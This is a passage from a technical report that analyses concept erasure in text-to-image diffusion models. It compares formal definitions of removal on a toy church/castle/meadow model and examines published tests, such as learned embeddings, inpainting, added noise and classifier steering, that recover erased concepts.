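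### When users supply pictures

Many editing tools start from the customer's image. Some use inversion, which runs the sampler backwards to find the starting noise that would produce the image, and then generate again from that noise. Weng and colleagues tried this with images of the erased category and an empty prompt. For the erasure methods without adversarial training, the category reappeared more than 90% of the time, as the avoidance account predicts for an empty prompt.

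The argument from purpose has a fair answer here, because the customer already had a picture of an airplane and the tool gave it back. Inpainting is closer to a real loss of control, because the model has to supply the missing part. Lu and colleagues found that a classifier still recognised the erased concept in 69.1% of the pictures that UCE and ESD-x models filled in, against 77.7% for the unedited model. The classifier's input was the whole picture, including the parts that no model had touched, so these figures exaggerate what the models supplied. Gradient ascent was not much better at keeping the concept out of inpainted pictures.

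Lu and colleagues had edited models finish pictures that the original model had begun. After five steps by the original model, the concept appeared in 42.7% of the images that UCE models finished, compared with 1.1% for gradient ascent. This result matters less for this view than it might seem, because a customer who can run the original model for five steps can run it for all fifty and doesn't need the edited one.

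Weng and colleagues propose a repair for image editing that does not change the weights. Partway through sampling, their module uses the unedited model's attention maps to find the region that matches the concept's name, and replaces that region with noise before the edited model continues. In the hardest inversion setting, this cut the reproduction rate by up to 40%. The repair works only because the service keeps a model that can still recognise an airplane. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about filters, which have to recognise Spiderman to block him.

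### When users hold the weights

Published weights are the hardest case because users can leave out a filter, or a module like the one Weng and colleagues propose. Only the edit to the weights remains. In tests by Lu and colleagues, learned embeddings brought the concept back in 71.2% of images from UCE models and 0.6% from gradient ascent models. For published weights, the argument from purpose favors destroying the concept, if the developer can accept the damage to unrelated concepts.

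A defender can still say that the edit makes users take a deliberate step to reach the concept. This might matter legally, since Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to ask for reasonable effort and to judge it partly by how hard the suppressed material is to extract. They add that it could also matter whether only atypical, adversarial use exposes the material. Judging by the figures for UCE, though, the extra step is not much of an obstacle to anyone who knows how to take it.

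Whether cutting the link is enough depends more on whether the user wants the concept than on who holds the weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that people can share Forget-Me-Not edits as small patches for Stable Diffusion. A user who is tired of getting dogs will install the mango patch, which works as well on a private computer as on a server, but a user who wants pictures in the style of an artist who has opted out won't install the patch that removes that style.

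## Formal definitions of concept removal

Supporters of the three views disagree partly because they define removal differently, so two people can examine the same edited model, reach opposite conclusions and both be right. Seven definitions from the literature can be written as formulas, and a model small enough to fit in a table shows which edits satisfy each one.

### A model that draws three kinds of picture

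Suppose a model draws only churches, castles and meadows, and users give it only the prompts "church" and "steeple" and an empty prompt. Let $C$ be the set of church pictures and $p(C\mid y)$ the probability that prompt $y$ produces one of them. Each cell below gives the percentages of churches, castles and meadows, in that order.

| Prompt | Original model | Relabelled model | Lowered model |
|---|---|---|---|
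| "church" | 90 / 8 / 2 | 1 / 1 / 98 | 1 / 79 / 20 |
| "steeple" | 60 / 30 / 10 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.2 / 75 / 25 |
| empty | 10 / 10 / 80 | 10 / 10 / 80 | 0.01 / 11 / 89 |

The relabelled model uses the redirection that Zhang and colleagues describe in *SELECT*. It responds to "church" as the original model responds to an anchor, here "meadow", and handles other prompts as before. The lowered model uses an edit that makes every picture of a church 900 times less probable relative to other pictures, whatever the prompt. For "church", this changes the weights from 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.001, 0.08 and 0.02. Dividing the new weights by their total, 0.101, gives the percentages in the table. These are the probabilities at a guidance scale of 1, where the sampler doesn't exaggerate the effect of the prompt.

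### Low probability for prompts that name the concept

The weakest definition sets a limit $\rho$ and applies it only to prompts that name the concept:

$$p_\theta(C\mid y)\le\rho\quad\text{for every } y \text{ that names the concept}$$

Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) use a version of this in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. For any prompt that contains the target's tokens, they want images with "no identifiable visual evidence" of the target. Read literally, that sets $\rho=0$. In practice, they treat removal as a matter of degree. Their method lowered recognition of camellias from 100% to 12% and of Chesapeake Bay retrievers from 100% to 16%, and they score it by combining such figures with how well the model preserves other flowers and breeds.

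With $\rho=1\%$, both edited models pass, even though the relabelled one generates as many churches for "steeple" as it did before the edit. Pham and colleagues, who train on diversified prompts, point out that real concepts have many such descriptions. For example, a user can request a banana as "a yellow fruit that monkeys love". They also found that a model still generated the concept with high probability after they added noise to the prompt's text embedding, so many embeddings close to that of the concept's name also produce the concept.

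*Receler* (Huang, Chang et al., 2023) widens the definition to cover any paraphrased prompt and any prompt learned by optimization. This rules out many more ways of generating the concept, but someone still has to decide what counts as a paraphrase. "Steeple" is a doubtful case, since 40% of the pictures the original model generated from it were of other things.

### Low probability for every prompt

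Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, drop the restriction on prompts altogether:

$$p_\theta(C\mid y)\to 0\quad\text{for every } y$$

The relabelled model fails because of "steeple". The lowered model passes with a limit of 1%, since none of its prompts produces churches more than 1% of the time.

Thakral and colleagues add two conditions, that for every prompt the probabilities of related concepts and of unrelated concepts should stay about the same. The small model can't meet them. If "church" stops producing churches, 90% of its pictures have to become something else, so castles and meadows can't stay at 8% and 2%. Real pictures can show several concepts at once or none, so a real model might be able to meet the conditions, but meeting them literally would mean replacing the churches with pictures that show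 none of the concepts it learned. The conditions make sense for prompts that never produced churches, but they don't specify what the model should draw for "church".

The definition is also broader than the training meant to achieve it. Thakral and colleagues generate their examples of the target concept from its name, and one term of their loss moves the prediction for the target towards the prediction for a neutral "null" concept. *Dark Miner* (2024) criticizes earlier methods for the same mismatch. Erasure has to cover an open set of all possible texts, but developers fine-tune on texts they have collected, and any bias in the collection leaves the model able to generate the concept.

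### Why the limit can't be zero

In the May 2025 preprint, Lu and colleagues wrote that a model from which destruction has truly erased a concept should no longer generate it "under any circumstances". No diffusion model with a standard random sampler can meet that demand literally. At each step, the sampler computes a mean from the current latent and adds Gaussian noise:

$$z_{t-1}=\mu_\theta(z_t,t,y)+\sigma_t\,\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

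A Gaussian has nonzero density everywhere, so whatever the network computes, the sampled latent has some chance of falling in any region of nonzero volume. The latents that decode to a recognizable church fill such a region, because a tiny change to one of them leaves the church recognizable. The probability of generating a church is therefore above zero for any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network.

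That probability may be extremely small. Stable Diffusion's latent has 16,384 numbers. If the nearest church were one standard deviation from the mean in each of them, the density there would be $e^{-8192}$, or about $10^{-3558}$, times the density at the mean. Samplers that add noise only at the start, when idealized to infinitely many steps, map starting noise to pictures reversibly, so every picture again has nonzero density. With a few large steps, a network could in principle be unable to produce a church, but sampling could not confirm this.

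A usable definition of concept removal needs a limit above zero on how often the model still draws the concept, and a lower limit takes more pictures to test. If an edited model draws no church in 500 pictures, the number Gandikota and colleagues generated per class, we can rule out a rate above about 0.6% with 95% confidence. A service that makes a million pictures a day could still produce thousands of churches. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million pictures with no church in them.

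"Any input" also needs a limit, because any model that restores photographs well will return a church when given a slightly noisy photograph of one.

### The closest distribution that meets the limit

Many edited models have a low probability of churches. George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, choose among them by asking which one differs least from the original. They measure how strongly a picture $x$ shows the concept by a forget energy $E(x)\ge 0$, and they average over a fixed population of prompts $\pi$:

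$$\min_p\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid y)\,\|\,p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid y)\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;x\sim p(\cdot\mid y)}\big[E(x)\big]\le\rho$$

If $E$ is 1 for churches and 0 for everything else, the constraint limits the average share of churches. To solve the problem, George and colleagues attach a multiplier $\beta\ge0$ to the constraint and, for each prompt, a multiplier $\lambda(y)$ to the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $p(x\mid y)$ to zero gives

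$$\log\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p_{\theta^*}(x\mid y)}+1+\beta E(x)+\lambda(y)=0$$

Solving for $p$, and choosing $\lambda(y)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the tilted distribution

$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{p_{\theta^*}(x\mid y)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}}{Z(y)},\qquad Z(y)=\int p_{\theta^*}(x\mid y)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}\,dx$$

The solution is unique for the prompts in the population because the KL divergence is strictly convex. All prompts share the same $\beta$ because there is only one constraint. Pictures without the concept keep their relative proportions, which determines what "church" should produce. The lowered model is exactly this solution with $\beta=\ln 900\approx 6.8$. For "church", it produces four times as many castles as meadows, as the original did.

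The cost of the edit is easy to calculate for one prompt. Suppose the limit cuts the churches for an empty prompt from 10% to 1%. The other pictures rise together from 90% to 99%, and the divergence is

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.10}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.90}\approx-0.023+0.094=0.071\text{ nats}$$

At that rate, someone trying to tell the edited model from the original by its output would need about 42 pictures, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1. Cutting the share to zero would raise the divergence from the original to 0.105 nats, so most of the divergence comes from the first nine tenths of the cut. For "church", the lowered model diverges by 2.2 nats. The relabelled model diverges by 3.7 because it also turns castles into meadows, which does nothing more to erase the concept.

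Averaging over prompts weakens the definition. If the three prompts are equally common and $\rho$ is 1%, the solution makes churches only about 346 times less probable, and the prompt "church" still produces a church 2.5% of the time. Suppose instead that one request in a thousand says "church" and the others never produce a church. The unedited model's average is then 0.09%, which already meets the limit, so the solution is to change nothing. The definition also doesn't cover prompts outside the population. If the population contains only "church", it permits any response to "steeple".

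In practice, George and colleagues choose the strength of the penalty directly instead of setting $\rho$, so the final share of churches isn't fixed in advance. They compute the energy from an image's average CLIP similarity to a few short descriptions of the concept. The energy is zero below a threshold, which is 0.22 in their Pikachu experiments, and grows exponentially above it. Without the threshold, every image is penalized to some degree. For Pikachu, accuracy on related concepts then fell to 8%, compared with about 76% with the threshold.

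The TILDE experiments trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 30 prompts per concept, all of which call for the concept, and used a vision-language model to answer yes-or-no questions about the generated images. By that measure, TILDE erased objects in 97% of images, compared with 62% for UCE and 61% for concept ablation. But accuracy on concepts related to the erased objects was 72% for TILDE, 87% for UCE and 91% for concept ablation. A model that had reached the tilted distribution would have left those related concepts almost unchanged, so the trained model evidently did not reach it. For characters, TILDE did better than both other methods at erasure and at keeping related concepts.

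### Low probability for an empty prompt

Lu and colleagues, in the published version of their paper, define destruction by the unconditional likelihood. As a limit on the pictures that an empty prompt produces, this is

$$p_\theta(C\mid\varnothing)\le\rho$$

The relabelled model fails because 10% of its images are still churches, while the lowered model passes. For a rare concept, the limit has to be relative to the original model. An unedited model presumably almost never draws Grumpy Cat for an empty prompt, so it would pass a fixed limit.

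Guidance can hide such an edit, as in the earlier example with castles, and the effect is stronger at the scales people use. If the sampler followed the guidance formula exactly, the probability of a picture $x$ would be proportional to $p(x\mid\varnothing)^{1-s}\,p(x\mid y)^{s}$. In the original model, churches and castles are equally common for an empty prompt, so with the prompt "church" and a scale of 7.5, the odds of a church against a castle would be $(0.9/0.08)^{7.5}$, or about 76 million to 1.

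The lowering edit divides both probabilities of a church by 900. Because the two guidance exponents add up to 1, the guided odds also fall by a factor of 900, to about 85,000 to 1. At that guidance scale, the lowered model still draws a church for "church" nearly every time. To bring the share of churches down to 1%, the edit would have to make them about 7.6 billion times less probable. In the relabelled model, guidance instead cuts churches from 1% of images to about one in a billion. A developer who checks these definitions only at a scale of 1 could therefore ship a lowered model that fails at the scale customers use.

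### No likely starting noise that gives the concept

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, start from a picture of the concept and ask whether the edited model can still produce it from ordinary noise. A concept counts as forgotten if, for pictures $x$ in $C$, there is no starting noise $z_T$ such that

$$z_T\text{ is a likely draw from }\mathcal N(0,I)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{PSNR}\big(G_\theta(z_T,y),\,x\big)\ge 25\text{ dB}$$

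Here $G_\theta$ is the sampler, and PSNR measures how closely two images match pixel by pixel. At 25 decibels, the typical pixel error is about 6% of the brightness range. Rusanovsky and colleagues find the noise by inversion, using the image's caption as the prompt.

Their measure of likelihood is the negative log density of the noise,

$$-\log\mathcal N(z_T;0,I)=\tfrac d2\log 2\pi+\tfrac12\|z_T\|^2$$

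With $d=16{,}384$, random Gaussian latents have an average negative log-likelihood of about 23,250, with a standard deviation of 91. The all-zeros latent has the highest density, with a value of 15,056, but random sampling never comes near it. A latent therefore counts as likely when its value is close to the average. Rusanovsky and colleagues compare the erased concept's distance from that average with the distance for ordinary photographs, so a ratio near 1 means the concept is about as easy to reach as an ordinary photograph.

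The ratio seems to compare squared distances from the score of random noise. In the paper's illustration, random noise scores 23,200, noise for ordinary pictures 24,900 and noise for a well-erased concept 34,400. The last two are 1,700 and 11,200 above random noise, a difference of 6.6 times, but the paper gives a ratio of about 43, which is 6.6 squared. If the distances are squared, a ratio of 2.49, the paper's example of poor erasure, means that the concept's noise scores about 1.6 times as far from random noise as noise for ordinary pictures does.

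Both edited models fail, because one starting noise that leads to a church is enough. Out of 10,000 equally likely starting noises for the empty prompt, about 1,000 would lead to a church in the relabelled model and about one would in the lowered model. Rusanovsky and colleagues found noises that produce the erased concept for all nine erasure methods they tested, and conclude that full erasure may be intractable.

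This may reflect the test as much as the models. The score depends only on the length of $z_T$, so noise containing a faint outline of the church would count as likely if its length were ordinary. Nearly reversible samplers can also reconstruct almost any picture from some starting noise, so even a model that had never seen a church might fail the test.

### No difference from a model trained without the concept

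General research on unlearning starts from data. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, give the standard aim as

$$\mathcal U(M,D,D_e)\simeq\mathcal A(D\setminus D_e)$$

An unlearning method $\mathcal U$ receives the trained model $M$, the data $D$ and the part to forget, $D_e$. Its result should match what the training algorithm $\mathcal A$ produces from the remaining data. Training is random, so both sides are distributions over models. The $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ version borrows an inequality from differential privacy, a standard for protecting individuals in a dataset. For every set $S$ of possible models,

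$$\Pr[\mathcal U(M,D,D_e)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal A(D\setminus D_e)\in S]+\delta$$

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. Here $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, not noise. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0$, no test can distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained one. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, any test outcome is at most about 10.5% more likely for one model than for the other.

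George and colleagues also treat a model retrained without the unwanted data as the gold standard. In the small model, the tilted distribution approximates this standard if the training data match the original model's percentages and retraining omits every picture of a church but keeps the captions of the rest. The remaining pictures with the caption "church" are then castles and meadows, four to one. A model that fits them perfectly is the tilted model in the limit of infinite $\beta$, and the lowered model is very close to it. The inequality, applied to the pictures rather than to the weights, holds for the lowered model with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=0.01$. For the relabelled model, $\delta$ has to be at least 0.6, because of "steeple".

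If the filter also deletes every picture with "church" in its caption, the word means nothing to the new model, which might treat it like an empty prompt and draw 11% castles and 89% meadows. On the prompt "church", the relabelled model, which draws 98% meadows, is now much closer to the reference than the lowered model, which draws 20%. A model trained on filtered data is therefore a fixed standard only once someone specifies the filter.

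George and colleagues measure closeness to the retrained model with FADE, which adds the KL divergences in both directions and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The sum would be infinite if one model gave churches some probability and the other gave them none, so exact zeros are a problem for this measure too. For art styles, TILDE scored 130, slightly better than UCE's 138.

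The definition doesn't mention concepts at all. A retrained model that still draws Mickey Mouse from holiday photographs meets it perfectly.

### Relearning that costs as much as learning

*Erased or Dormant?* judges erasure by whether it is reversible, and that approach suggests a definition by cost. Let $N_\theta(q)$ be the number of training steps on pictures of churches after which a model draws them with probability $q$. Removal then means

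$$N_\theta(q)\ge N_{\text{filtered}}(q)$$

The right-hand side is the cost for a model that never had the concept, so this definition, too, depends on a filtered-data model.

The tables of probabilities can't show whether an edit meets this definition, because models with the same outputs may have different weights. Suppose the model starts with a score for each kind of picture, shared by all prompts, then adds a score specific to the prompt and turns the sums into probabilities with a softmax. The lowering edit could then subtract 6.8 from one number, the shared score for churches. Undoing the relabelling takes almost the same change, since bringing churches back from 1% to 90% for "church" means raising one score by 6.8. If each training step can move a score by at most 0.1, both edits take at least 68 steps to undo.

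Relearning in this model would therefore be equally easy after either edit, even though one of them made churches improbable for every prompt. A real network might also keep everything it needs to draw a church and add a penalty that applies whenever one begins to appear. So an edit that makes a concept improbable for every prompt may still not remove the network's knowledge of it.

*TRACE* (2025) gives an even stricter definition, under which complete erasure leaves the model with no distinguishable representation of the concept at any point in generation. This seems to conflict with preserving neighbouring concepts. To keep drawing castles with steeples but not churches with steeples, a network has to tell them apart, and the features it uses to do so look a lot like a representation of churches.

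### Deciding what counts as a church

Every definition needs a way to decide which pictures belong to $C$. The next table shows the verdicts with a limit of 1% and a guidance scale of 1.

| Definition | Relabelled | Lowered | What identifies the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that name it | passes | passes | a classifier or a viewer |
| Every prompt | fails | passes | a classifier |
| Closest distribution | fails | passes | CLIP score above a threshold |
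| Empty prompt | fails | passes | a classifier, or a set of example pictures |
| No likely starting noise | fails | fails | the people who choose the example pictures |
| Filtered data | fails | depends on the filter | the filter on the training data |
| Relearning cost | fails | fails | the training pictures, and a test for when the concept is back |

Dark Miner's formula includes the detector as a binary function. Lu and colleagues use an ImageNet classifier for objects and a separate classifier for styles, but George and colleagues argue that vision-language models are much more reliable than either. George and colleagues also use the same CLIP model in training and in their CLIP-based scores, so those scores miss what the penalty misses. Their yes-or-no questions come from a different model, so they are a better check.

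Under an imperfect detector, an edit that replaces a concept with its nearest neighbour will look worse than one that replaces it with something clearly different. Suppose a classifier mistakes 2% of castles for churches and makes no other mistakes. For the prompt "church", the lowered model draws 79% castles, so the classifier reports about 2.6% churches when the true figure is 1%, and the model fails. The relabelled model draws almost no castles and passes.

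Rusanovsky and colleagues avoid classifying the output by comparing it with an image that already shows the concept. But a model could draw a good church that fails their PSNR test because its details differ from the photograph's.

### Which definitions come with a proof

George and colleagues prove that a model with the right denoising steps reaches the tilted distribution. For each latent, they define a weight $F_t$, which is large if denoising from there tends to end in a picture without the concept. Let $P_\theta$ and $P_{\theta^*}$ be the probabilities of a single step in the edited and original models. The theorem assumes that at every step

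$$\frac{P_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)}{P_{\theta^*}(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)}=\frac{F_{t-1}(z_{t-1},y)}{F_t(z_t,y)}$$

Multiplying the ratios along a whole path cancels every intermediate weight and leaves $F_0/F_T$. The final weight $F_0$ is proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$, with the strength $\beta$ absorbed into $E$. The theorem assumes that $F_T$ is the same for every starting noise, so the probability of each picture changes by a factor proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$, which is the tilt.

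The proof doesn't show that training satisfies its assumption. The loss compares gradients, and George and colleagues note that even a loss of zero wouldn't establish the equation above. They don't claim that perfect training yields the target or that training converges.

The assumption can't hold exactly in their setting. Both models take Gaussian steps with the same variance, so the logarithm of the left-hand side is a linear function of $z_{t-1}$. At the last step, $-E$ would have to be linear in the final latent. But $-E$ never rises above zero, and a linear function with an upper limit is constant, so the energy would have to be the same for every picture. With many small steps, the equation can hold approximately, and the theorem is best read as a reason to expect roughly the right distribution. Any guarantee would also cover only what the CLIP energy measures, so it wouldn't apply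 to a church with a low CLIP score.

UCE has a more solid guarantee, but for a much weaker definition. Its closed-form solution can give "church" almost exactly the old keys and values of "meadow", but the guarantee covers only the embeddings on the edit list. Retraining from scratch meets the filtered-data definition by construction, but requires the computation that erasure is meant to avoid. Wang and colleagues point to provable methods that approximate retraining with less computation, but these are for linear models, and the U-Net is far from linear.

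## Whether recovery with frozen weights shows that knowledge remains

If researchers get an edited model to draw a church again without changing its weights, that does not by itself show that the weights still held knowledge of churches. Every such test gives the model some help, and the help may supply the information about what a church looks like. Similarly, someone who has never seen a church could draw a passable one from a good enough description.

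When a recovery test gets a model to draw a church after that concept was erased, the information that makes the picture a church can come from the edited weights or from the test's own input. In most tests it comes partly from each, and only the part from the weights is evidence that the model kept the concept. The same problem affects inversion, which Rusanovsky and colleagues use to look for a starting noise that reproduces a given picture, and fine-tuning, which *Erased or Dormant?* uses because most earlier tests only varied the prompt.

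### Seven erasure methods under the same tests

Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and the styles of three painters from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They first generated pictures with the concept's name as the prompt, then tried to bring the concept back in several ways. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, averaged over the objects only, because the team judged styles by CLIP similarity. The last column gives the rate for concepts that the edit was supposed to leave alone.

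| Method | Name as prompt | Learned embedding | Extra noise | Original model's first 5 steps | Original model's first 10 steps | Inpainting | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 69.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 68.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
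| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 66.8 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 63.8 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 61.7 | 52.2 |

Searches for adversarial prompts also brought concepts back from all seven kinds of edited model, in 3.7% to 26.8% of pictures.

If the tests only supplied the concept, every method should give about the same figure within a column. Inpainting comes close to this, but the other columns don't, so the edited weights clearly affect the outcome. The table doesn't show whether the weights that do well contain knowledge of churches in particular, or only enough general skill to use what the test gives them.

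### Learned embeddings

In this test, Lu and colleagues took 100 pictures of the concept and searched for a text embedding that makes the frozen model draw similar ones. Researchers originally developed the technique to make a model draw something it has no word for, such as a particular toy, from a few photographs. Because it was designed to supply concepts, its success may not show that the model kept the concept after erasure.

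An embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has only 768 numbers, about 1.5 kilobytes at 16 bits each, and no spatial layout, so it can't contain an outline of a church. The U-Net has to produce every shape from weights that were trained earlier. But it needn't have learned those shapes from churches. A model that had seen castles, clock towers and graveyard crosses but no churches might assemble a building that a classifier accepts as a church, if the embedding specified the right mixture. A French horn would probably be harder to assemble from related objects, since few of them have a coil of tubing that ends in a wide bell. Recovery rates for individual concepts would therefore be more useful here than the averages.

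For UCE, there is a further reason to think that the test finds the concept, because the layers that turn keys and values into a picture keep their old weights. The three-vector example earlier in the report left open whether one embedding could imitate "church" in many layers at once. In practice, a close enough embedding usually exists, since learned embeddings brought the erased object back in 71.2% of pictures, almost as often as the same models drew objects that had not been erased (75.0%).

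RECE, which also removes embeddings that would regenerate the concept, is a clearer example. Adversarial prompts recovered the concept in only 7.2% of its pictures, but learned embeddings recovered it in 58.2%. A prompt must consist of actual tokens, while a learned embedding can lie anywhere in the embedding space, including the parts that RECE's search never reached.

At the other end, learned embeddings recovered the concept in only 0.6% of pictures after gradient ascent, no more than the concept's name did. General damage doesn't fully explain this, because the models still drew unrelated objects recognisably in 52.2% of pictures when prompted with their names. But nobody measured how well learned embeddings work in these models for concepts that the edit left alone. If an embedding learned for golf balls produced them only 5% of the time in a model from which gradient ascent had erased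 churches, the 0.6% for churches would reflect the poor performance of learned embeddings in damaged models more than any loss of knowledge about churches.

### Pictures that already show part of the object

For the inpainting test, Lu and colleagues covered the centre of a picture with a white square and had the edited model fill it in. The square was 225 pixels wide in a 512-pixel-wide picture, so it covered about 19% of the area and left the rest visible. They then ran the classifier on the whole picture.

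The unedited model scored 77.7%, and the seven edited ones scored between 61.7% and 69.1%. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so several of the differences between methods could be chance. We can't tell how much the filled-in area contributed to any score, because there is no score for the same pictures with the white square left blank. If pictures of churches with a blank square over the door already score 60%, the test measures very little about the models.

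The amount that stays visible also depends on the object. A central square might hide most of a golf ball but only the door and windows of a church. It hides almost nothing of a style such as Van Gogh's, because his brushwork surrounds the square, and a model can continue a texture without any knowledge of whose it is. Inpainting would test styles better if the square hid something the rest of the picture doesn't suggest, such as the village in *Starry Night*.

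CLIP scores for the covered area alone are more useful, since they exclude what the model was shown. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, ESD-x 26.8, RECE 26.3 and STEREO 22.7. When the four edited models drew pictures from the concept's name, nearly all the pictures lacked the object, and the scores were lower, at 22.4 for UCE, 21.1 for ESD-x, 21.2 for RECE and 19.6 for STEREO. All four therefore filled the covered area with something that resembled the erased concept more than those pictures did. The difference was smallest for STEREO, at 3.1 points, compared with 4.5 for UCE, 5.1 for RECE and 5.7 for ESD-x.

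The edited model has less to work with when it completes a picture that the original model began with 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps. On Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, the latent after five steps is roughly 0.13 times a picture plus 0.99 times noise, so a person looking at it would see only noise. The network can detect more, because averaging over a block of 16 by 16 positions, a quarter of the picture's width, shrinks the noise to about 0.06. A block whose average value in the clean latent is 1 contributes 0.13, or twice as much. After ten steps it contributes about 0.21, more than three times the noise. The edited model therefore receives a rough layout with the large shapes in place, but almost no detail.

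Given a rough layout, UCE finished the erased object in 42.7% of pictures after five steps and 62.1% after ten. This fits Lu and colleagues' use of an empty prompt as UCE's anchor. The word "church" should then have little effect on the sampler, and a model with an intact unconditional prediction will develop a church-shaped blur into a church. ESD-x, which also pushes the sampler away from churches, finished fewer of them.

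The rates rise with the number of steps that the original model runs. At 50 steps, every method would reach the original model's rate, whatever the edit had destroyed. STEREO's rate rose more than sixfold between five and ten steps, and neither figure is the "true" one. A fair reading would compare these rates with how often a model that had never seen the object produces it from the same partly denoised image, but Lu and colleagues include no such model among their baselines.

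Still, these results are some evidence that recovery finds knowledge left in the model. RECE and task-vector models received the same kind of half-finished pictures, and after five steps RECE completed 36.5% of them and task vectors 2.4%. A blur alone evidently isn't enough to produce a picture of a church. The model has to supply details such as towers and windows, and the RECE models did so much more often.

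### Extra noise

Adding noise during sampling gives the model almost no information about the erased concept. The noise is random, so it can't describe a church, and the prompt is still the ordinary one. Of all the tests, this one should come closest to only finding knowledge already in the model.

Lu and colleagues found strong evidence that knowledge remains after erasure. With the standard deterministic sampler, the edited models drew the erased concept close to 0% of the time when prompted with its name. With a common sampler that adds a moderate amount of noise at each step, ESD-x models drew it in 20.4% of pictures, UCE models in 16.9% and ESD-u models in 13.0%. The test added no information about churches, so the concept in these pictures can only have come from the weights and the word.

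Their own version of the test adds more noise than a standard sampler would. It raised the rate from 20.4% to 30.7% for ESD-x, from 13.0% to 27.7% for ESD-u, and from 16.9% to 21.9% for UCE. This comparison is less clean because they generated 24 pictures per prompt with different noise settings and used CLIP to pick the one that best matched the concept. If the baseline used one picture per prompt, some of the improvement comes from having 24 chances.

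After extra noise, UCE models had a CLIP score of 30.65 and ESD-x models 30.56, above the unedited model's 30.2 in the completion test. The edited models are unlikely to draw churches better than the original. Their scores are much more likely to be high because CLIP was also used to select the images. The classifier was not used in the selection, so its results are a better guide.

If every picture from a UCE model had an independent 16.9% chance of showing the concept, at least one of 24 would show it about 99% of the time. The observed rate was 21.9%. Some of the shortfall may come from the heavier noise spoiling pictures, or from CLIP choosing badly. The most likely explanation is that UCE models often redraw certain objects under noisy sampling and almost never redraw others. In that case, UCE might keep the concept for churches but not for French horns, and the average rate would not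 describe either object.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, repeated the noise test with a single picture per attempt. It recovered the concept in 9% of cases for objects, 0% for styles and 4% overall. They counted only cases in which the edited model had already suppressed the concept under ordinary sampling, and used other methods and concepts, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that much of the test's power comes from repeated attempts.

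Lu and colleagues also give a proof sketch for why noise should work. Their claim is that, with noise, an edited model has a probability above zero of producing a picture of the erased concept. The argument goes in four steps:

- They assume that some latents exist for which the edited model's noise prediction still contains a weak signal of the concept.
- They assume that the deterministic sampler never visits those latents.
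- Random noise at each step widens the set of latents that the sampler can reach, and a theorem about random processes then gives it some chance of coming near them.
- Once there, the weak signal gives the sampler some chance of completing the concept.

The first assumption is the point in dispute, so someone who believes that an edit destroyed the concept would reject it, and the rest of the argument wouldn't change their mind. The conclusion also doesn't need the assumption, because a sampler that adds noise at every step has some chance of drawing a church whatever the model's weights, as the section on definitions explained. The conclusion therefore holds whether a model kept everything about churches or never learned anything about them. Unlike the proof, the measured rates are evidence that knowledge remains, because they are far above what an untrained network would achieve.

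### A separately trained classifier

Lu and colleagues also trained a small classifier to recognise the erased concept in noisy latents, and used its gradient to steer the sampler. Avoidance changes the second term of the guidance formula, $\log p(c\mid z_t)$, and the new classifier provides a fresh version of that term:

$$\log p_\theta(z_t) + s\,\log p_{\text{new}}(\text{church}\mid z_t)$$

If the first term still gives churches their old probability, steering should bring them back. The test therefore comes closer than the others to separating avoidance from destruction. The classifier supplies less than it may seem to, because telling churches from other things takes less knowledge than drawing one. But it adjusts all 16,384 numbers of the latent at every step, so it could in principle determine much more of the picture than a single text embedding can.

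Lu and colleagues report that the classifier brought back the erased concept in 47.8% of pictures from ESD-x models, 45.6% for UCE, 33.3% for RECE, 30.2% for task vectors, 5.8% for STEREO and 3.7% for gradient ascent. Adding extra noise raised the rate to 75.6% for UCE and 73.3% for ESD-x, about as high as their rates for concepts that nobody had erased. The researchers tried 24 steering strengths, so repeated attempts may partly explain these figures too. But gradient ascent reached only 4.1% with both the classifier and the noise, so the combination can't produce a church from just any weights.

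The task-vector result is odd because Pham and colleagues designed the method to lower exactly the term that this test leaves to the edited model. Learned embeddings recovered the concept from task-vector models only 6.2% of the time and half-finished pictures only 2.4%, yet the classifier recovered it nearly a third of the time. One explanation is that the edit only partly destroyed the concept, making it rarer but not rare enough to stop a strong classifier from recovering it, as guidance did in the earlier example of churches and castles. The other is that the classifier supplied the concept, and a task-vector model keeps enough general skill to use it, while a gradient-ascent model doesn't. The recovery rates can't distinguish the two.

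### Signals from inside the original model

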